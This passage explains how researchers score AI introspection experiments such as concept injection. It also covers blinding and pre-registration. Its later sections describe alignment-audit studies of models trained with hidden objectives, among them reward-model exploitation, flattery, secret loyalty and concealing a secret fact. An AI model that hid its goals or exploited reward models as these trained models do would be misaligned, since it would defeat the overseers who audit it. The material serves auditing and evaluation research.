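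Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they planted wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. A judge read a description of one activation and estimated whether the hint had caused the model's wrong answer. The researchers could check these estimates because they had also asked each question without the hint. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, while scores on some other tests kept rising. One explanation they offer is that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

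## How should a model's reports about its own internal states be scored?

A natural language autoencoder needs a second model to describe an activation. Researchers can also ask the model itself about its internal states, but they still have no correct description to compare its answer with. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about inner life, so they can produce fluent self-reports whether or not they have access to their internal states.

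Concept injection gets around this by putting something known into the model. Researchers record the activation that the model computes for a word such as "bread" and subtract the average activation for many other words. The difference is a vector *v* associated with bread. During an unrelated conversation they replace the activation *h* at one layer with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* sets the strength, and ask the model whether it notices anything. The text of the conversation does not mention bread. The researchers chose the word, so they have a reference for the answer.

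### Lindsey's experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried this on nine of Anthropic's Claude models with 50 words. He told each model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

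A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. An injected vector also pushes the model to write about the injected concept. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The order matters because a model that has just written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

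The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials. This figure is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best, with only 50 trials for each combination. None of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials without an injection, but that result is also compatible with a true false detection rate of up to about 3%.

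Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made the model say yes. He injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found that the model did not say yes more often.

### What Lindsey's judge saw

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the responses. Its prompt for judging whether a response named the right concept included the question, the response, the injected word and sample answers built around that word. The judge was therefore comparing free text with a concept it had been given. The instructions told it to accept the word "or a closely related concept", which left it to determine what counted as close.

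For "secrecy", the model's answer was something related to concealment, hiddenness or privacy. For "poetry", it was language itself, or perhaps poetry. A judge who did not know the words would probably have matched both answers correctly, so knowing the words may not have raised the score much. But Lindsey does not report how many successes depended on a loose match.

Detection was easier to score fairly. The judge received a separate prompt that left out the injected word and asked only whether the model claimed to have noticed an unusual or injected thought.

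Another experiment in the same paper used a blind identification test. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, and asked the model what word it was thinking about. The judge received only the model's reply and ten words, and chose the word most closely related to the reply. One was the injected concept and the other nine were random decoys from the same list. All the models did substantially better than chance. Lindsey could rescore the responses from the main experiment this way without running the models again.

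A model can pass that test without noticing anything, though. Injecting "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" when asked for a word, just as it makes the model more likely to write about bread in an essay. The blind test shows that the reply carries information about the injection, but answering Lindsey's main question also requires knowing whether the model recognised that something had happened.

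### Detecting an injection without knowing what it was

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that their activations are unusual without identifying what changed. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect a thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent responses to injections, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Llama's ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model claimed a detection in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

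"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses (3,542 of 4,733) and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Both models tended to guess concrete, pleasant and common things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models could partly read the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it more.

Other experiments also separated detection from naming. In one, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at the middle and later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the answers than wrong ones. Qwen seems to have started with a default guess and switched to the right word only under the influence of the continuing injection.

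Lindsey finds a model's detection of an injected concept more interesting than its correct naming of that concept, because a model influenced by a "bread" vector tends to talk about bread anyway.

### Favourite guesses

A model that favours one guess can be marked correct by accident. Suppose a model detects every injection, never reports one in a control trial, and always names water as the injected concept. Lindsey's list includes oceans, fountains, aquariums, snow and frosts. A judge who accepts closely related concepts might pass "water" for all five, which is 10% of the list, even though the model's answer didn't depend on which concept was injected.

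Control trials cannot reveal this. In a control trial the model says it detects nothing and names no concept, so the researchers learn nothing about its guessing habits. Correct denials in all 100 control trials show that the model does not invent injections, but it could still invent the content of every injection it detects.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed their judge, Claude 3 Haiku, the injected word. They told it to be "VERY lenient" and accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "food" for "hamburger". "Apple" is not among the 821 concepts, but "fruit", "cherry", "banana" and "lemon" are. If the judge accepted "apple" for a dozen concepts, Qwen's habit would have produced about 50 hits, only a small part of its correct answers. They noticed that the judge was sometimes too permissive, and in one experiment they counted exact mentions of the word instead.

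A short list of common objects would make the problem worse, because a word the model often guesses would be close to more of the answers. A team can measure the problem by shuffling the injected words among the responses, as in a permutation test. It should use only responses that claim a detection, since the others would fail whichever word they were paired with.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

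Researchers need to combine the rate of correct detections with the rate of false ones. A model that always says yes detects every injection but cannot tell an injection from a control trial. Psychologists use the sensitivity index *d′*, which appeared earlier in the tests of how explanations affect LLM judges:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of injection trials in which the model says yes, the false-alarm rate is the share of control trials in which it does, and *z* is the same bell-curve conversion as before. For a hit rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 1%,

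*d′* = −0.842 − (−2.326) = 1.48

A model that says yes equally often in both kinds of trial scores zero, whether it does so 1% or 100% of the time.

Lindsey instead subtracts the false-alarm rate from the success rate, which gives 19 percentage points in this example. A model with 60% hits and 41% false alarms would also get 19 points, but its *d′* would be only 0.48. The first model has a higher *d′* because its false alarms are so rare that even a modest number of detections stands out.

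*d′* is undefined when there are no false alarms, because *z*(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to count half a false alarm. With a 20% hit rate and 100 control trials, this gives a *d′* of 1.73. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, which Lindsey's data cannot rule out, *d′* would be 1.04. Teams should therefore run many more control trials when false alarms are rare.

Lindsey's 20% also counts only trials in which the model both detected the concept and named it, so the hit rate for detection alone must be at least as high. A team that wants to report both abilities should calculate *d′* from the yes-or-no answers and score the names separately.

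### Control trials without an injection may not be enough

Injecting a concept into a model might make the model more likely to agree with strange claims about itself. Ordinary control trials would miss this effect because they contain no injection. Lederman and Mahowald tested for it by injecting concepts while asking questions whose answer should be no.

In one test, the researchers told Qwen that they could give it the sensation of having hands and asked whether it had any. With an injection at one combination of layer and strength, Qwen said yes 29% of the time. It also said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always said no to that question.

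These figures greatly reduce the apparent sensitivity. At the same layer, Qwen detected injected thoughts in 53.9% of its coherent responses, averaged over strengths. There were no false alarms in 30 ordinary control trials, and counting that as half a false alarm gives a *d′* of about 2.2. If the 29% for hands is used as the false-alarm rate instead, *d′* falls to about 0.65. The comparison is rough because the 29% comes from a single strength and the two questions differ in plausibility, but much of the apparent detection could be a willingness to agree.

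Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript of another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. Qwen had no evidence about the other model, but at many layers it said yes about as often as it did about itself. They therefore doubt the self-reports at those layers. At some of the earlier layers, Qwen said yes more often about itself than about the other model, hands or the cow, and they base their case for genuine detection on those earlier layers.

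### Choosing from a fixed list

Teams can avoid needing a judge to interpret the model's reports by giving the model a list of answers to choose from. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about the injection. They fixed the model's reply in the first part in advance, so the model could not infer the injection from its own strange writing. Any effect on the answer had to come from information the model had stored while reading the first part.

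For the yes-or-no question, the researchers measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes". With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3% (*d′* = 0.13). When they added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9% (*d′* = 2.15). The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, which then reported an injection in 97% of cases without one. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do in general.

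To test naming, they listed nine concepts and "no injection" in a freshly shuffled order and asked for a number. Shuffling prevents a preference for a particular number from raising the score, and a number leaves a judge nothing to interpret. But the model can still have a favourite concept. These are some of the results with the added document, after the researchers removed the "no injection" option:

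| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average over all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The model chose "programming" almost every time the researchers injected it, but also about 36% of the time when they had injected something else. Testing only "programming" would therefore overstate how well the model reads its own states. "Love" has a much lower score but gives better evidence that the model can read its states, since the model chose it eight times as often when it was injected as it did on average.

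Because the researchers injected every concept equally often, a model that always named its favourite concept would average only 11% across the nine concepts. The actual average was about 30%, so the answers depended partly on which concept was injected.

However, these answers are self-reports only in a loose sense. The researchers read them from the 62nd of the model's 64 layers, where the information was near its peak, and it faded before the model produced any text. This method measures what an observer can extract from inside the model, which may be more than the model would have told a user.

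### Asking where the injection was

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked the model where a concept had been injected instead of asking it to name the concept. Their prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to answer with a label or "none". They recorded whichever allowed answer the model scored highest as its first word, so it could not use its own writing as a clue. They varied the labels and shuffled their order in some versions. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

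| Model | Right position named after an injection | "None" chosen without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six versions of the labels. The researchers kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in a calibration run, so typical concepts would probably score lower. With random vectors of the same size, the models scored below 10%.

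The second column of results, which covers trials without an injection, is needed to score these reports. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama named the right position 36% of the time when there was an injection, so it had some information about where the injection was. But when there was no injection, it chose "none" in only 13% of trials and reported a change that had not happened in the other 87%. Its claim that an injection had occurred was therefore nearly worthless as evidence.

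Zou and colleagues traced detecting an injection and locating it to different attention heads. "Gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position at all, and "router heads" help select which one. The researchers set the gate heads' outputs to those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. Detecting and locating are therefore partly separate processes in these models, much as detecting and naming seem to be in Lederman and Mahowald's.

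### A protocol with more demanding controls

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) adds controls that the other designs mostly lack. Its protocol alters a model's computation while the model works on an ordinary benchmark question, then prompts it to report whether anything changed. Sham runs with no alteration supply the false-alarm rate. Random alterations that disrupt the output to a similar degree test whether the model is detecting general damage rather than the specific change. A copy of the model also answers the same questions, given only the visible text. If the copy does as well, the altered model may have relied only on its own output. This copy has the same role as the input-only baseline in tests of activation descriptions.

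The answers of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters distinguished altered runs from sham runs at about chance level, with an AUROC of 0.5007 over 11,216 paired trials. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, so 0.5 is chance.

When every model fails a test, the test itself may be at fault, so Ferrara trained a model to report such alterations. It classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. Its *d′* of 5.15 is the highest possible score for a test of this size after the half-a-trial correction to both rates. A simple classifier trained on the activations of two of the ordinary models also recognised alterations, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%, so those activations contained information that the models did not report.

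Qwen2.5-7B came closest. It gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable trial, but it was less confident after an alteration, and its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. A team that records only the yes-or-no answer would miss this difference in confidence.

The controls were incomplete in practice. Ferrara matched the disruption properly for only one model, overshot for a second and used fixed-size alterations for the other six. These gaps matter less than they would for a positive result, because the models did not even distinguish altered runs from sham runs.

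Unlike Ferrara, Zou and colleagues found clear success in models of similar size, but they had chosen the layer, strength and concepts that gave the highest accuracy, and they told the model exactly where to look. Ferrara's alterations were more varied and came in the middle of other work. Small models may well be able to report some internal changes in favourable conditions but fail to report most others.

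### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

Fair scoring can establish that a model's answer depends on an injection, but researchers still disagree about whether that dependence is introspection. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a 2026 critique by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched manipulation of their input. If so, a model may simply react to anything unusual in its input or activations, as a reader reacts to a misprint, without introspecting.

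Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between anomaly detection and introspection. They use Lindsey's definition, which requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the internal state it describes, and not to rely on the model's earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just put the state into words. By this definition, a model that detects an anomaly in its own activations is introspecting if it meets all these conditions. Lindsey concedes that he has only indirect evidence for the last condition and that a simple anomaly detector could explain his results.

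Part of this dispute is about what a word means, which no experiment will settle, but the rest is testable. Researchers could change the activations in some trials and the text in others, match the two kinds of change for how much they disturb the model, and ask the model which change had been made. A model that only detects anomalies would confuse the two. The *d′* for this choice would be more informative than another yes-or-no score against trials in which nothing was changed.

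Researchers also dispute whether naming an injected concept shows that a model recognises it. Lederman and Mahowald object that the concept can persist inside a model and influence its choice from a list without the model recognising it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Their 32-billion-parameter model tended to name concepts better with the prompts that improved its detection, which may hint at a shared ability, but they found no significant link of this kind in two larger models.

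All these tests also use states that researchers created. A model that detects an injected vector may still give the wrong reason for refusing a request or choosing one answer over another, and users usually see reports of this second kind.

### Reports of feelings

Some of the models in Lindsey's study also described how the injection felt. After an injection of "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 wrote of echoing architectural spaces and reverberations that felt "both ancient and immediate". Researchers can check the mention of amphitheaters against the word they chose, but they have nothing to check the rest of the description against. In other trials the model claimed emotional responses to the injection, and Lindsey says his experiment was not designed to test such claims.

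The problem remains even if the injected word names an emotion, such as "sadness", which was on Lindsey's list. If a model given this vector says that it feels sad, and a blinded judge picks "sadness" from ten options every time, the test shows that the vector influenced the report. But the report is scored against the word the researchers used to compute the vector, and nobody has independently established that a model carrying this vector feels sad, or feels anything. The same vector would probably also make the model write a sad story, which an author can do without being sad.

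Without an agreed reference, researchers can't tell which reports of feelings are hits and which are false alarms, so they can't calculate a *d′*. They can measure whether the reports are consistent, whether they change with the strength of an injection, and whether they also appear without one. But a model trained to describe feelings could pass all these checks whether or not it had any. Denials of feelings are equally hard to validate, since a model can learn to give those too.

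## How is an AI evaluation blinded in practice?

Researchers can score a model's report of an injected concept because they chose the concept. They can test other tools the same way, by hiding a fact in a model and keeping it from everyone who produces or scores the outputs.

Suppose a team claims that its tool can read facts a model has learned to hide. A coordinator trains 40 copies of a small model. Each copy learns which of ten cities a fictional company has chosen for its new factory, and learns never to reveal it. The tool writes a paragraph about each copy, and three judges try to work out the city.

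### Drawing the facts and holding the key

The coordinator uses a random number generator to draw a city for each copy. People who choose secrets by hand tend to choose memorable ones, and judges with similar tastes can guess them. A random draw keeps the chance rate at 10%. Each draw is independent, so some cities will come up more often than others. If every city appeared exactly four times, a judge who knew this could work out some answers by elimination.

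The coordinator keeps the key, a list that links each copy to its city, and takes no part in running the tool or scoring. This prevents judges from seeing the key or picking up hints from a colleague who has seen it. The tool's developers receive the copies under random codes, without training files or dates that might reveal the cities.

Published studies differ in who does the blinding. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, the first author collected 90 chatbot answers, coded and reformatted them, and withheld the key to the codes until outside raters had finished. This keeps the raters blinded, but one author controls everything that happens before scoring. *Can large language models be trusted?*, which tests answers about perinatal depression, used an independent third party to remove the identifying information.

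A coordinator can also publish the key's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the key does, to prove later that nobody changed the key. This is safe for a list of 40 cities, each chosen from the same ten, because there are 10⁴⁰ possible lists. Publishing the hash of a single city would reveal the answer, because anyone could hash all ten names and compare.

### Collecting and cleaning the outputs

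The coordinator locks the full set of outputs, including blank and garbled ones, before scoring starts. Otherwise, the team can adjust the tool after a few misses, rerun the failures or stop while the score is high. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a study of how models assess their own answers, likewise fixed its sample for human review without using the automated judges' scores.

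The coordinator then mixes in two kinds of comparison. The first is 20 outputs from the tool run on an untouched model, which never learned a city. These show how often the tool suggests a secret that doesn't exist. The second comes from ordinary chats with the 40 trained copies. A language model without access to the tool reads each chat and writes a paragraph in the same format. If judges can identify the city from these paragraphs, ordinary chats are enough to reveal it without the tool.

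*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes another way to tell whether an auditor learned a secret from the tool or from the model's reply. With some prompts, the auditor could guess the secret from the model's ordinary reply. With others, the researchers asked for the secret directly and the model refused. A refusal reveals nothing about the secret, so a correct guess had to come from the tool or from luck. Luck matters a lot in one test, where the secret is the user's gender and the auditor has one guess.

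Before judging begins, the coordinator removes names, timestamps and running numbers from the outputs and puts them all in the same format. How much to standardise is a matter of judgement. In the lumbar fusion study, the researchers standardised fonts, spacing and heading styles but kept each model's wording, lists and paragraphs, so a model's usual style could still be visible to the judges.

*AI in the Hot Seat* went further in its comparison of seven language models with five physicians. A cardiologist edited the models' answers to match the physicians' style without changing the medical content. The 30 evaluators were also told that all twelve respondents were doctors in training, so they had no reason to look for signs of AI. This disguise is strong, but it requires deceiving the evaluators. It also depends on an editor who knows which answers came from a model and could improve one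 by accident. In the factory test, a script that applies the same rules to every output would be safer.

### Scoring and opening the key

Each of the three judges reads the outputs alone and in a different random order. For each output, they record whether it suggests that the model is hiding a location and which of the ten cities fits best. They can't discuss the outputs or change an answer after submitting it, so one confident judge can't sway the others.

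LLM judges need a fresh session for each output, and somebody has to read the exact prompt they receive, because a judge can match known human scores whether or not its prompt leaks the answer. Zhang and colleagues' prompt contained the expected scores, even though they had already validated their judges on 14 examples with known human scores. The judges got all 14 right in each of five repetitions.

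The coordinator opens the key only after receiving every answer. An early look would let the team drop a judge or extend the test when the results disappoint. A script then counts the hits, using the answer that most judges gave and breaking ties by lot. The results might look like this:

| What the judges read | Outputs that suggest a hidden location | Right city chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's paragraphs, trained copies | 31 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
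| Paragraphs from ordinary chats, trained copies | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Tool's paragraphs, untouched model | 13 of 20 | No city to find |

Chance would produce 12 or more hits about once in 2,600 tests, so the tool's paragraphs almost certainly carry some information about the city. The chats produced about as many hits as chance would. But the tool also suggested a hidden location in 13 of 20 runs on a model that had none, so its output is poor evidence that a model is hiding anything.

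Three judges who read the same 40 outputs don't provide 120 independent trials, because they can share a wrong belief. If all three associate trams with Lisbon, they will all answer Lisbon for a copy that learned Melbourne. Checking their answers against the random key exposes the mistake. In an evaluation without a key, such as a rating of essays, readers could mistake the same agreement for confirmation.

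### Scoring twice

Judges sometimes need the reference, as in the earlier tests where LLM judges graded questions they could not answer. Two-stage scoring allows for this by having the judge record a blind score first, then see the reference and score the output again. The team publishes both scores.

In the factory test, the judges might pick the right city for 12 of the 40 copies when blind, but accept 27 paragraphs as good descriptions once they know the cities. Hindsight could explain some of the 15 extra matches. Others may be genuine, because a judge who doesn't know that Valparaíso has funiculars can't use that clue until they learn the city and check. To estimate how many matches are due to generous judging, the team can show other judges the same paragraphs with randomly chosen wrong cities. If those judges accept 20 of 40, the true cities produced only seven more matches than the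 wrong ones.

For a mathematical proof, the second score is usually the better measure of correctness. The first score still shows how many verdicts depended on the reference. A short reason for each change helps readers decide whether the judge noticed a real error or deferred to the official solution.

A blind score can still be affected by criteria drift, in which people refine their standards as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they happen to see. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites work by Shankar and colleagues (2024) on this problem. Practice outputs reduce the drift, and a random order keeps it from favouring one system. The blog post suggests having experts decide which pieces of information matter for each request, then having a language model look for them in the outputs. In the factory test, an expert could list facts about each city, such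 as "on the coast" or "in South America", before the tool produces anything.

### Checking whether the blinding held

Judges may still recognise a source even without names. A team can test this by asking them to guess each source after they have finished scoring.

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compared answers about mouth cancer from models with and without access to the official German guideline. Three specialists scored the answers against a reference from the guideline, without being told which model had written each one. In the first round, the researchers replaced the models' names with letters, but this did little to hide which system had the guideline, because it cited sources in 89.3% of its answers and the others did so in only 6.0% to 25.3%.

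The researchers therefore wrote a script to delete the citations and had the specialists score a new round. When asked which answers had used the guideline, the specialists were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, where chance would give 50%. Vollmer and colleagues concluded that the blinding had failed. They suggest that experts could recognise the answers based on the guideline even without citations, because those answers were more complete and better grounded.

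If the quality of the answers revealed their source, cleaning could not have hidden the source without also removing what made the answers better. A judge who guesses correctly may have recognised the source and raised the score, or noticed the quality and inferred the source. Asking judges what gave an answer away helps to separate the two, since "it mentions the right margin for surgery" is better evidence that the judge noticed the quality first than "it always uses bullet points".

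Vollmer and colleagues based their main conclusions on records of what the models had retrieved and on an LLM judge that was not told which answers had used the guideline. Access to the guideline raised accuracy on a five-point scale by 0.64 points according to the LLM judge and by 0.61 according to the specialists. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because a language model may detect the same signs as an expert, so the LLM judge should be given the same guessing test. The specialists also agreed closely with one another (a reliability of 0.965, where 1 is perfect), which shows that judges can be highly consistent even after blinding has failed.

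Blinding worked better in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*. After scoring, three orthodontists guessed which of three models had written each of 30 answers. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, against 33% by chance, and the researchers concluded that the blinding had worked. But if each percentage refers to 30 guesses, the orthodontists were right about 38 times out of 90, and random guessing would do at least that well only about 5% of the time. The answers may have revealed a little about their source, though far less than in the cancer study.

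Other checks cannot replace asking the rater to guess which model produced each output. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) compares generative models in 1,885 blind pairs. It tests whether the rater favoured one side of the screen, whether their choices drifted with the order of presentation, and whether they decided repeated pairs differently, and it reports none of these problems. But a rater who recognised one model's output every time and always preferred it would also pass these tests.

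### Anthropic's auditing game

The factory test has real counterparts in research on alignment audits, which look for undesirable goals in a model. Samuel Marks (not the Marks who criticised remote viewing) and colleagues at Anthropic describe one such test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and its errors can reward odd behaviour, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong.

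Four teams then investigated the model for concerning behaviour and its causes, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and did not find it.

Marks and colleagues call this a blind auditing game, but only the investigators were blinded. Whoever decided whether a team had found the objective had to compare its explanation with the real one, and so knew the answer. This matters most for partial answers. A team that reports "it puts chocolate in recipes" has found a symptom, and a judge who knows the cause may credit the team with understanding more than it reported. An outside judge who doesn't know the real objective could instead read each team's report and choose which of several equally detailed objectives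 it best matches.

Generous judging is unlikely to explain all three successes, because the objective was too unusual to guess easily. The game is weaker evidence about which methods work. The successful teams could search the training data, so their success doesn't show that examining the model's internals would have been enough. And if access had made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the outside team. The researchers also studied eight auditing techniques in an unblinded follow-up, which can show how a technique works but not whether someone who didn't know the objective would have found it.

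In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI agent that did not know the behaviour questioned each model and made ten predictions about what it was. A language model that knew the true behaviour then decided whether any of the predictions described it. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

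Making ten predictions gives the agent more chances to pass by luck. If each prediction had a 4% probability of passing by accident, at least one would pass in 34% of runs, close to the agent's basic score. The actual rate of accidental matches is probably lower, since the agent scored only 22.3% with the worst tool, using the same number of predictions and the same judging procedure. The researchers could measure this rate by scoring each set of predictions against the other 13 behaviours, or by having the agent investigate an unmodified model. The comparison between tools is more reliable than either score, although a tool that leads the agent to make more varied guesses would still have an advantage.

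Secrets like these are hard to reuse because anyone who has read *AuditBench* knows the 14 behaviours, and future language models may learn them in training. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the overall results appear to include those models. A new test needs new secrets and investigators who have not seen the old ones.

### How often AI evaluations report blinding

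Most figures on blinding come from health research. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review, covers 142 studies, of which 29% reported blinded evaluators, 14% reported unblinded ones and 56% did not report either. Some of that 56% may have used blinding, so the true share could be between 29% and about 85%. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Huo and colleagues of 137 chatbot studies, which found that evaluator blinding was among the safeguards described poorly or left out.

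Recent reviews of narrower topics find similar gaps. Song, Makhdzir and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes*, found full blinding to the source in only 6 of 24 studies. Of the 41 health studies in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* that used an LLM judge, only 15 reported any measure to control the judge's bias. By comparison, 44 of the 52 clinical trials in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reported blinded assessors. These included all 18 trials in which an assessor rated the outcome, though 5 of them did not explain how they kept the assessors blind.

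Even less is known about AI research outside medicine. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined how 284 papers from language-technology conferences described their human evaluations. The study asked 37 questions about each paper, but none about blinding. The typical paper reported only 7 of the 20 details the study considered most important for repeating the work. Among papers that gave some information about their raters, 13% had their own authors do the rating, and authors know what result they hope for even if someone hides the source of each output.

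Some teams don't blind their evaluators even when it would be easy. In *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, evaluators knew which reports physicians had written and which had involved AI. The researchers acknowledge that they could have hidden this, because the evaluators scored each report separately. They also acknowledge that this knowledge may have contributed to the AI-assisted reports' large advantage.

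Researchers could measure how much the labels affected the scores by having new evaluators score the same reports without labels. Using the same material is essential. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians rated 99% of the models' citations as relevant when unblinded and 86% when blinded. But the physicians obtained the unblinded answers themselves, while a third party obtained the blinded ones by asking different questions. The gap also came mainly from one model. For these reasons, it cannot show how much blinding changed the ratings.

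## What does pre-registration add to blinding?

Blinding limits what judges know when they score an output, but researchers can still change their analysis after they see the results. Pre-registration limits those changes. Suppose the tool in the factory test is useless and the team has not decided how to combine its three judges' answers. Any one judge has about a 4% chance of getting eight or more of the 40 cities right by luck. If the judges guess independently and the team can report whichever judge did best, the chance that the reported score is eight or more rises to 12%. A dated plan to use the majority answer would have kept the team from picking the best judge, which more careful blinding could not do because every judge was already blind to the answer.

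Pre-registration cannot replace blinding either. If Lindsey had registered the exact judge prompt for his concept-injection experiment, the judge would still have seen the injected word and could still have accepted loose matches.

### Choices to fix in advance

The plan for the factory test needs an entry for every choice that the team could later make in its own favour:

| Choice | Entry for the factory test |
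|---|---|
| Prompts | The exact text that the tool and the trained copies receive, and the version of each model |
| Number of attempts | One paragraph per copy, with no reruns |
| Exclusions | None, so judges must pick a city even for a blank or garbled paragraph |
| Options and decoys | The ten city names, plus 20 outputs from an untouched model |
| Rule for a match | The city that most judges choose is the one in the key, with a random draw to settle ties |
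| Judge's prompt | The full instructions and, for an LLM judge, the model version |
| Main measure | The number of matches among the 40 trained copies |
| Stopping rule | Scoring ends after these 40 copies, whatever the result |

If each of these eight choices has only two defensible options, the team could run 256 versions of the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* compares 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for a number seen beforehand to pull an estimate towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented their agreement as proof that the result was robust.

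An entry also has to be precise. This one is too vague:

> Judges will assess whether the tool's paragraphs identify the right city, and we will exclude invalid outputs.

Suppose the tool gets seven matches and ten of its 40 paragraphs are garbled. Once the team knows that none of the ten matched, it can call them invalid. Luck produces at least seven matches in 40 about 10% of the time, but at least seven in 30 less than 3% of the time. A precise version removes that option:

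> Three judges who have not seen the key will each choose one of the ten cities for every paragraph, including blank or garbled ones. The city that most judges choose will be the answer, and we will settle ties by random draw. We will claim that the paragraphs reveal the city only if at least eight of the 40 answers match the key.

### Registered reports

Researchers can file a pre-registration on a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted without anyone's approval. For a registered report, a journal's reviewers assess the question and methods before the results exist. If they accept the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes the paper whatever the outcome. The reviewers can spot an unblinded judge while there is still time to change the design. They are also blind to the results, so they can't favour papers with positive findings.

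*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

This gap of 52 percentage points does not directly measure how much ordinary papers inflate their results. Researchers who are sure of publication may be more willing to test ideas that will probably fail, and they may choose the format especially for disputed claims. Either tendency would lower the share of positive results in registered reports, even if ordinary papers did not inflate theirs.

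Riskier hypotheses can't easily explain the 96% success rate, though. Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so their studies would find support only about 80% of the time even if every hypothesis were true. Either the ordinary studies were unusually likely to detect real effects, or many negative results were never published. With the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false positive, you would expect a 44% success rate if about half the hypotheses were true.

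### Proposals for AI research

A 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried this kind of review. Authors submitted papers without experimental results, and reviewers judged the argument and the proposed experiment. One aim was to stop research groups from unknowingly repeating each other's unpublished failures. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* describes a full review cycle that followed in 2021. The workshops called these papers "pre-registered", but they are closer to registered reports because they were accepted before the experiments were run.

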